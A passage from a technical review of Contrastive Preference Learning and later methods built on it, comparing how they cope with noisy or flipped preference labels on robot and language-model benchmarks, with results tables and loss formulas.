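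The human labels came from the Preference Transformer paper, whose two-phase method uses a transformer network as its reward model. There were only 100 labels for each medium-expert dataset and 500 for each medium-replay dataset, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a separate network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer. They used its predictions to label the D4RL recordings densely, then trained CPL only on these predicted labels, without behaviour cloning.

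In the table, a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

| Dataset | Human labels | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on Hopper medium-expert and clearly worst on Walker medium-replay. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels for the second dataset may not follow regret. The developers of Preference Transformer had told them that a single person made those labels using rules planned in advance.

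Cho and colleagues' argument suggests another explanation, that the replay data mix policies of many skill levels, but this alone is not enough to explain the low score. Hopper medium-replay has the same kind of mixture, and CPL scored higher than P-IQL there. CPL also did well on both medium-expert datasets, which mix two skill levels. Mixed skill could still matter in combination with the way that person labelled Walker.

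The test can't separate these explanations because the unusual labels and the mixed recordings occur in the same dataset. Nobody relabelled the same segments by regret or tested Walker recordings from a single policy with labels that followed the same rules.

The preference predictor is a third possible cause. It came from direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO), a method by An and colleagues that was also the source of CPL's bias regulariser. Hejna and colleagues used the DPPO code for this experiment and kept the predictor's settings, so the main difference between the two methods was the loss. When Rajaram and colleagues ran DPPO on the same four datasets, its scores were close to CPL's, including 47.2 on Walker medium-replay.

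The similar scores suggest that the problem comes from something the methods share. This could be the predictor, which may have learned the person's rules badly from 500 examples. It could also be the way both methods train the policy, because DPPO's loss compares distances between actions much as CPL's does. Preference Transformer's score of 76.6 shows that the labels contained enough information to learn a much better policy.

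### Flipping labels for a close relative of CPL

No published experiment seems to have flipped a known share of CPL's training labels and measured the effect. Rajaram and colleagues come closest with their tests of DPPO. They randomly flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the human labels, leaving out ties, and trained each method eight times.

| Dataset | Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
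| Walker medium-expert | DPPO | 108.7 | 108.8 | 108.8 | 108.6 |
| Walker medium-expert | Preference Transformer | 109.7 | 109.9 | 109.4 | 93.7 |
| Walker medium-replay | DPPO | 47.2 | 47.2 | 41.0 | 28.1 |
| Walker medium-replay | Preference Transformer | 74.4 | 74.6 | 71.7 | 61.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | DPPO | 108.1 | 100.3 | 28.9 | 55.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | Preference Transformer | 89.6 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 53.1 |
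| Hopper medium-replay | DPPO | 69.0 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 32.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | Preference Transformer | 74.5 | 86.3 | 49.8 | 58.7 |

DPPO tolerated 10% flipped labels on all four datasets. At 20%, its score on Hopper medium-expert fell from 108.1 to 28.9, then partly recovered at 40%. More noise shouldn't help, so the result probably depends heavily on which of the 100 labels were flipped. CPL got its best result in the human-label test on this dataset, using the same kind of predictor, so it may be just as fragile there.

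Flipping 40% of the labels on Walker medium-expert made no difference to DPPO, so good labels can't have been very important for a high score. CPL's score of 109.2 on the same dataset is therefore weak evidence that it learned from people's preferences. Similarly, offline reinforcement learning can do well on some D4RL datasets even with the wrong rewards, which is why Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL in most of their experiments.

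Rajaram and colleagues' own method, SARA, was less affected by flipped labels. It rewards behaviour that resembles the preferred segments as a group, so a single mislabelled segment has less influence. On these four datasets, its scores with 10% or 20% of labels flipped stayed within five points of its scores with none flipped.

Other noise tests also leave out CPL. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes flip rates of up to 30%, but compares only methods that learn a reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tests language models. DPO was one of the two methods most sensitive to flipped labels, and three losses designed for noisy labels were less affected. These results are relevant because DPO is a one-step case of CPL with a reference policy, but they don't show how flips affect long robot segments.

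### When most human labels contradict the reward

Yang and colleagues checked human labels against the true reward in two datasets of a simulated hand turning a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons for recordings of human demonstrations and 55% for recordings of a policy cloned from demonstrations. Yang and colleagues conclude that the labels are exceptionally noisy and limit how well their method can perform.

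If these errors were random flips, a flip rate of 0.6 would turn a true preference probability of 0.731 into 0.454, and a learner would favour the worse action. Yet DPPO scored 76.3 and 75.1 on the two datasets, and Yang and colleagues' method, FB-PbRL, scored 70.2 and 89.0.

There are several possible reasons for this. The task gives little reward until the pen is in position, so people may have judged progress that the reward doesn't measure. A label can contradict the rewards in a segment and still be correct according to regret. The recordings may also be good enough that a learner can succeed by staying close to them. Each dataset has only 100 labelled pairs, so the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points, and the true rate of contradiction could be close to 50% in both.

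Yang and colleagues also added noise to 2,000 simulated labels for a four-legged robot. With a noise ratio of 20%, FB-PbRL's performance declined gradually and still beat that of the other methods. Near 50%, its performance dropped sharply and its lead shrank. The noise ratio is higher than the share of labels reversed, because the noise turned some clear preferences into ties. If reversals and ties were equally likely, a ratio of 50% would reverse only a quarter of the clear preferences.

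The paper discusses CPL as related work but doesn't test it. The noise curve that extends to 50% covers only FB-PbRL and DPPO, and DPPO's return had little room to fall. Even with clean labels, it averaged 309 on the four tasks, compared with 847 for FB-PbRL.

### Ignoring a share of the labels

In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) propose a loss that does not force a policy to fit every label. They use it to fine-tune diffusion policies, which produce a robot's movement by refining random noise over several steps. Like CPL, RoDiF assumes that preferences follow advantages and trains the policy without a reward model. It also uses the original policy as a reference, as DPO does.

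RoDiF treats each label as a vote for the policies that agree with it. Suppose two of ten labels are wrong. A search for a policy that satisfies all ten would rule out the correct one, which agrees with only eight. RoDiF therefore accepts any policy with at least eight votes. To make this trainable, it replaces each vote with the probability $P_i$ that the policy assigns to label $i$. With a temperature of 1, the loss for $N$ labels is

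$$-\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}P_i-\nu(1-c)N\right]\right)}.$$

Here $c$ is an upper estimate of the share of wrong labels, and $\nu$ is a scaling factor close to 1. Once the votes pass the threshold, the gradient fades, so training does little to satisfy the remaining labels. Each label's contribution to the gradient is also proportional to $P_i(1-P_i)$. For a flipped label to which the policy gives a 5% probability, this factor is 0.0475, compared with 0.95 in the ordinary logistic loss.

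In a simulated task where the arm had to pass obstacles on the left, RoDiF succeeded 88% of the time with clean labels, 86% with 20% of labels reversed and 84% with 30% reversed. The best of three competing methods scored 76%, 77% and 78% under the same conditions. The benefits were smaller elsewhere. In a block-sorting task, fine-tuning raised the share of runs that followed the preferred order from 23% to 38% with clean labels, and to 33% with 30% reversed. Vatsa and colleagues did not compare RoDiF with CPL.

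Their data also made reversed labels easier to overcome. They paired every preferred recording with every rejected one, then reversed the labels on some pairs, so each recording still appeared in many correct comparisons. For two of the five tasks, they chose $c$ using the true share of reversed labels, which a user wouldn't know. For the other three, they kept $c$ at 0.45 throughout, so a high estimate can work.

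CPL could use this loss with its own preference probabilities as the $P_i$, and the policy would still be the only network to train. But the main result of the convergence theorem would no longer hold. In the earlier example of a labeller who prefers the pull to the jerk 75% of the time, plain CPL learns to pull 75% of the time. With the new loss, the expected number of votes per label is $0.75P + 0.25(1-P)$, which is highest at $P = 1$, so training would push the policy towards always pulling and lose the information about how much better pulling is.

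CPL would also still need its bias regulariser to discourage unseen actions, because two policies with the same score gaps receive the same votes.

RoDiF guarantees that the correct policy stays among the acceptable ones, but other policies may be acceptable too. If a policy can disagree with 20% of the labels, the labels it disagrees with could be correct ones. For example, if only a tenth of the comparisons show the gripper closing on the handle, a policy could get all of those wrong and still pass the threshold. Systematic errors make this more likely, because a policy that follows the labeller's mistaken rule can collect more votes than the correct one.

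## How later methods adapt CPL

Most methods that build on CPL keep its loss, or the version with a reference policy, and change the labels or the segments. Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), a method for language models, changes the definition of regret instead. Only one of the five methods below was compared with plain CPL on the same recordings and kind of feedback. The others use CPL as a component or give it different labels, so their gains aren't evidence of a fault in CPL's loss.

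### Labels from a vision-language model

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human labeller with Gemini, Google's model for text and images. Its method, PLARE, gives Gemini the first, middle and last frames of each of two segments and a short task description, such as "to open the drawer". Gemini describes and compares the two sequences, and a second query turns its answer into a label. PLARE then trains the policy with the usual CPL loss, including the bias regulariser.

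The researchers used 10,000 comparisons on each of four MetaWorld tasks, with recordings from Hejna and colleagues. RL-VLM-F, the closest competitor, fits a reward model to the same Gemini labels and then runs implicit Q-learning. All results are percentages.

| | Drawer Open | Sweep Into | Plate Slide | Door Open | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini labels that were wrong | 30.0 | 30.6 | 19.3 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
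| Success: cloning | 61.5 | 49.3 | 39.1 | 57.5 | 51.9 |
| Success: RL-VLM-F | 67.4 | 65.1 | 49.0 | 65.2 | 61.7 |
| Success: PLARE | 84.9 | 65.5 | 58.7 | 70.9 | 70.0 |
| Success: CPL with true labels | 87.0 | 84.0 | 57.0 | 85.0 | 78.3 |

The last two rows use the same loss, so they come closer than the DPPO tests to measuring how wrong labels affect CPL. With more than a quarter of the labels wrong, the mean success rate was 8 points lower. The drop varied widely between tasks. It was 2 points on Drawer Open and 18 points on Sweep Into, although about 30% of the labels were wrong on both. Gemini's mistakes are not random flips, and some evidently lower the success rate more than others.

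PLARE also beat RL-VLM-F by 8 points on average, so this experiment gives no evidence that CPL handles such errors worse than a two-phase method does. Luu and colleagues suggest that RL-VLM-F's reward model needed more tuning for offline use.

They made two adjustments for unreliable labels. First, they dropped the pairs that Gemini labeled equal, which helped on all four tasks. The largest gain was 5 points on Plate Slide, where Gemini had labeled 36% of pairs equal. A tie in the CPL loss pulls the two scores together, which erases any real difference that Gemini failed to detect. Second, they tuned dropout for each task, but this added little. The mean would have been 68.7% at CPL's usual dropout rate of 25%. They didn't try training without dropout, so the experiment doesn't measure how much protection it gives.

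With true labels, CPL scored 57.0% on Plate Slide, close to the original figure for sparse data. Cho and colleagues got only 41% to 45% when they reran CPL, so their low score probably came from something in their setup.

PLARE also worked on a real robot arm, which learned to pick up a banana and open a drawer from 100 recordings of a person controlling it. PLARE had the highest success rate on both tasks, though each method had only ten trials per task.

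### Measuring progress against demonstrations

Some of the same researchers later replaced the labelling model with a comparison to expert demonstrations. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, estimate how much of a demonstration a recording has completed, in the right order, by matching their camera frames. If $p_t$ is this estimate at step $t$, a segment of $L$ steps that starts after step $t$ has the score

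$$R(\sigma) = p_{t+L} - p_t.$$

When there are several demonstrations, the PGPG method uses whichever gives the segment the highest score, so a robot isn't penalized for following a different but valid strategy. In each pair of segments, PGPG labels the one with the higher score as preferred, and it discards pairs whose scores are close.

This rule is close to ranking by regret. In a deterministic task where every step carries the same penalty, ranking two equally long segments by regret is equivalent to ranking them by how much $V^*$ rises between their first and last states. PGPG uses progress in place of $V^*$. The rules differ once the task is complete, because an arm resting at the goal has no regret but makes no progress. PGPG therefore ranks resting at the goal below a good approach to it, which avoids a problem that may have hurt CPL on Cho and colleagues' full-length recordings.

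Luu and colleagues tested the rule on Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They started from policies that succeeded about 40% of the time and collected 500 more recordings with each. When they labelled segments by adding up $p_t$ over all the steps, which favours segments that start late, training lowered success at lifting a cube from 44.0% to 32.0%. Labelling by the difference in progress instead raised success to 96.7%, with the same loss and recordings. But when they measured progress with another matching algorithm, dynamic time warping, using the difference lowered success on three of five tasks.

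The preferred segments also had to include enough good behaviour. When the researchers used demonstrations only to score the segments and trained on the robot's own recordings, success at lifting the cube fell to 32.7%. Adding 40 demonstrations to the training data raised it to 95.3%.

#### CPL without log-probabilities

PGPG also changes the policy. Diffusion and flow policies, which refine random noise into a movement over several steps, can represent two equally good grips where a Gaussian policy can't. But their log-probabilities, which CPL needs, are hard to compute.

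PGPG uses a prediction error instead. For a diffusion policy, it adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a recorded action and has the network predict that noise. A network usually does this better for actions that its policy is likely to take. The loss therefore makes the replacement

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} \;\longrightarrow\; K\Big(\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2\Big),$$

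where $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ are the predictions of the policy in training and the reference policy, and $K$ is the number of refinement steps. Flow policies use a similar error in predicting the direction from noise to the recorded action. CPL's convergence theorem doesn't cover either substitute.

These policies produce 10 to 16 actions at a time, so PGPG computes one term per group of actions instead of one per step. This reduces CPL's heavy memory use.

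#### Results against CPL and filtered cloning

On Robomimic, Luu and colleagues compared PGPG with reference-policy CPL trained on labels from the benchmark's true rewards. The two did about equally well on tasks with frequent rewards, except that PGPG was worse with a flow policy on one task. PGPG did better on the two tasks that give a reward only for success. Both methods use the same loss, so the comparison is between their labels. When reward comes only at the end, labels based on it don't distinguish progress from drifting, as in the earlier drawer example.

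The hardest test was LIBERO-10, ten simulated household tasks such as putting two groceries in a basket. The researchers fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, a pretrained robot model with 3 billion parameters, using five demonstrations and 20 of the model's own attempts per task. They compared only segments that began at about the same level of progress, and gave rejected segments a weight of 0.25, half of CPL's usual $\lambda$.

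PGPG raised the average success rate from 50.5% to 72.1%. Filtered cloning, which imitated the demonstrations and the model's 75 successful attempts out of 200, reached only 64.8%, even though it used the simulator's success signal and PGPG didn't. Filtered cloning did better on two tasks, including placing a book in a caddy (72.7%, against 58.7% for PGPG). Neither method got above 3.3% at putting two moka pots on a stove, a task the model had failed in all 20 of its attempts.

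### Adding failures that nobody recorded

*Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* (Qiu et al., 2026) addresses CPL's problem with unseen actions by creating more rejected segments. Its method, PREFORL, starts from recordings that it can sort into successes and failures, with no human comparisons. According to Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, it creates rejected versions of a successful segment either by adding random noise to the actions or by finding the most similar state in a failed recording and using the action taken there. The states stay the same, so the compared segments differ only in their actions.

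A one-dimensional example shows why the noise helps. Suppose the successful action is 0 and the policy uses CPL's squared-distance score with $\alpha=1$. If the only rejected action is 0.5, the loss keeps falling as the policy's action moves further below 0, even though the data contains no actions there. If noise produces rejected actions at 0.5 and −0.5 equally often, the average loss is lowest when the policy's action is 0, where it is 0.576, compared with 0.694 at 1.

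The table gives the scores Paper Notes reports for PREFORL and CPL. CPL compared the successes with the recorded failures. The first four rows are normalised scores for a simulated hand, and the last three are success rates for simulated walking and hopping.

| Dataset | CPL | PREFORL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pen, human | 100.1 | 119.1 |
| Door, cloned | 3.6 | 16.3 |
| Hammer, cloned | 13.2 | 28.4 |
| Relocate, expert | 110.2 | 111.2 |
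| Walker, medium | 85.3 | 98.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 0.0 | 98.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 47.3 | 100.0 |

This is direct evidence of a weakness in plain CPL, but only with this kind of label. A failed recording may contain many good movements before the mistake, and comparing it with a success discourages all of them. Regret labels would credit the good movements. In Hejna and colleagues' test with human labels, CPL scored 109.1 on a Hopper medium-expert dataset, so its complete failure here probably comes more from the labels than from the recordings.

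PREFORL's invented labels can also be wrong. Adding noise to a good action may produce another good action, and an action borrowed from a failed run may have been sensible if the run failed for a later reason.

PREFORL's theory describes only a more reliable form of imitation. If the synthetic failures cover every action in the states that successful runs visit, driving the loss to zero makes the policy match the one that produced those runs. In practice, PREFORL beat ordinary cloning on nearly all of 16 image-based MetaWorld tasks. On Soccer, it succeeded 67.7% of the time, compared with 25.0% for cloning.

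### Separate answers about preference and safety

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* introduces PreSa, which uses preferences about which segment does the task better and separate labels for whether each segment is safe. If a labeller only states a preference between a fast drive that clips a barrier and a slow one that doesn't, that preference can't show how much the collision mattered.

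It trains on the preferences with reference-policy CPL, and uses the safety labels as a constraint. Let $\psi_\theta(\sigma)$ be a segment's discounted sum of $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\beta$ is a scaling factor, and let $z$ be the average of this score over the dataset. With $y=1$ for a safe segment and $y=-1$ for an unsafe one, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal L_{\text{CPL(KL)}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-y(\psi_\theta(\sigma)-z)}}\right]\geq\delta.$$

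A safe segment with a score 2 above average contributes 0.88 to the constraint, while an unsafe one with the same score contributes 0.12. During training, PreSa gives the safety term more weight while the average contribution is below $\delta$. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising $\delta$ from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the cost of unsafe behaviour from 2.21 to 0.72, where 1 is the limit. The normalised reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54.

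PreSa stayed within the cost limit on 14 of the 17 simulated tasks for which the paper lists individual results, but often by giving up reward. On four tasks with balls and drones, it averaged a reward of 0.28 and a cost of 0.29. A method that learns separate reward and cost models averaged a reward of 0.53, but its average cost of 1.71 was well over the limit.

The preference labels in these tests were based on partial return. The paper justifies this by noting that reward and optimal advantage lead to the same optimal policy. But CPL learns from rankings of short segments, and reward and optimal advantage can rank those segments differently.

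The researchers also collected human feedback on simulated driving. PreSa drove safely 85% of the time, compared with 77% for CPL trained on a single overall preference. CPL had no safety labels, so the result supports asking people about safety separately but doesn't show a fault in CPL's loss.

A theorem in the paper shows that as the dataset grows, PreSa's safety score on it better predicts its score on new segments, provided they come from the same source. The theorem doesn't guarantee safety in the states the learned policy reaches by itself.

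### RePO: behaviour-dependent regret for language models

Kim and colleagues developed RePO by adapting PPL's score to language models. The main change is a reference model, as in DPO. Let $u_t$, $v_t$ and $m_t$ be the probabilities of step $t$ of a response under the model in training, the reference model and $\mu$, the model that wrote the response. For a response of $T$ steps, the score is

$$\alpha\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{u_t}{v_t} + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\log\frac{u_j}{m_j}\right],$$

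and the usual logistic loss compares the scores of the two responses. The first sum alone gives DPO. Dropping the reference model as well gives CPL's score without discounting. The second sum is PPL's correction for later mistakes, which RePO averages over the rest of the response at each step. Later steps appear in more of these averages. In a response of five steps, the log-probabilities under $\pi_\theta$ have total weights of 1, 1.25, 1.58, 2.08 and 3.08. In a response of 200 steps, the last one has a weight of about 6.9. Solutions to mathematical problems usually end with the answer, so RePO may gain simply by training harder on the part that contains it. A version of DPO with the same weights would test this, but Kim and colleagues didn't include one.

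#### Results on mathematical reasoning

For the mathematics experiments, one model generated eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones to get more than 60,000 pairs. They then fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight language model. The table shows percentage accuracy on five tests. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), the strongest competitor, learns from responses individually marked as good or bad, and PreSa's safety term builds on the same idea. "Pseudo" marks the version of RePO that assumes $\mu$ assigned probability 1 to each response it generated.

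| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH | MATH500 | AMC23 | Minerva |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.7B | Before training | 61.7 | 48.5 | 48.6 | 30.0 | 9.6 |
| 1.7B | DPO | 77.3 | 53.4 | 52.8 | 32.5 | 16.9 |
| 1.7B | KTO | 79.7 | 54.4 | 56.6 | 35.0 | 17.3 |
| 1.7B | RePO | 80.5 | 54.5 | 57.4 | 30.0 | 20.6 |
| 1.7B | RePO, pseudo | 80.7 | 54.8 | 54.4 | 25.0 | 25.7 |
| 4B | Before training | 78.8 | 61.2 | 64.2 | 32.5 | 19.9 |
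| 4B | DPO | 87.9 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 35.0 | 27.2 |
| 4B | KTO | 90.8 | 67.4 | 67.6 | 55.0 | 25.7 |
| 4B | RePO | 90.6 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 42.5 | 22.4 |
| 4B | RePO, pseudo | 91.1 | 65.7 | 65.4 | 47.5 | 23.5 |

RePO beat DPO on four of the five tests at each size. But with the larger model, KTO beat RePO on all five, so the paper's claim that RePO consistently outperforms DPO and its variants is too strong. The comparison also favours RePO, because the researchers tuned the training settings on the mathematics data only for RePO. They chose a learning rate ten times as high as the one for the other methods.

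These results also don't test RePO's main argument about unfinished work. The labels depend on whether a complete solution is correct, so there are no later mistakes to predict. All the solutions came from one model, which rules out conflicts between authors of different skill. This may be why the pseudo-label version did about as well as the one with real probabilities.

Using real probabilities instead of pseudo-labels helped RePO slightly on general chat responses from four different models. With the larger Qwen3, RePO's length-adjusted win rate against a reference system was 55.1%, compared with 51.7% for the pseudo-label version, 52.3% for KTO and 32.9% for DPO. Real policy labels also mattered more on mixed data in PPL's robot experiments.

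In one experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens (short pieces of text) from correct solutions and labelled the unfinished versions as rejected. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised the smaller model's GSM8K accuracy under DPO from 72.6% to 77.7%, while its accuracy under RePO stayed near 80%. They conclude that RePO already favours finished solutions without these examples. However, DPO scored 77.3% in the main comparison without the extra pairs, so much of its apparent gain could come from differences between training runs.

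The experiments show that RePO can improve on DPO, but they don't include CPL or PPL, so we can't tell from them whether RePO's correction would improve CPL.

### What each remedy requires

The methods differ in what they need beyond a set of labelled segments:

| Method | Needs | How its tests use CPL |
|---|---|---|
| PLARE | A vision-language model that can judge the task | As its training loss, and with true labels as a benchmark |
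| PGPG | Demonstrations, camera images and a reference policy | As its training loss, and with reward labels for comparison |
| PREFORL | A way to tell successes from failures | Plain CPL as a competitor on the same recordings |
| PreSa | A safety label for each segment and a reference policy | As part of its loss, and with overall preferences for comparison |
| RePO | A reference policy and, ideally, the behaviour policy's probabilities | No comparison |

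Older datasets often lack the behaviour policy's probabilities, and one language model's probabilities can be unusable for another that tokenizes text differently. These problems are one reason RePO has a pseudo-label version. Even when the probabilities are usable, the correction in RePO and PPL can do harm if the labels follow optimal values, as in the earlier grasping example.

A reference policy is easier to get, since behaviour cloning on the recordings provides one. It keeps the learned policy near behaviour that may be poor, and it doesn't correct wrong labels. RoDiF tolerates some wrong labels, but it needs an upper estimate of how many there are.

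Changing the pairs requires no new recordings. PGPG's rule of comparing segments from the same level of progress could also work with human labellers, who tended in the delivery van study to favour segments that started in a good position. PREFORL's synthetic failures need no new recordings either, but they only teach the policy what to avoid near recorded successes. If no recording shows a grip that works, someone has to demonstrate one or let the robot try.
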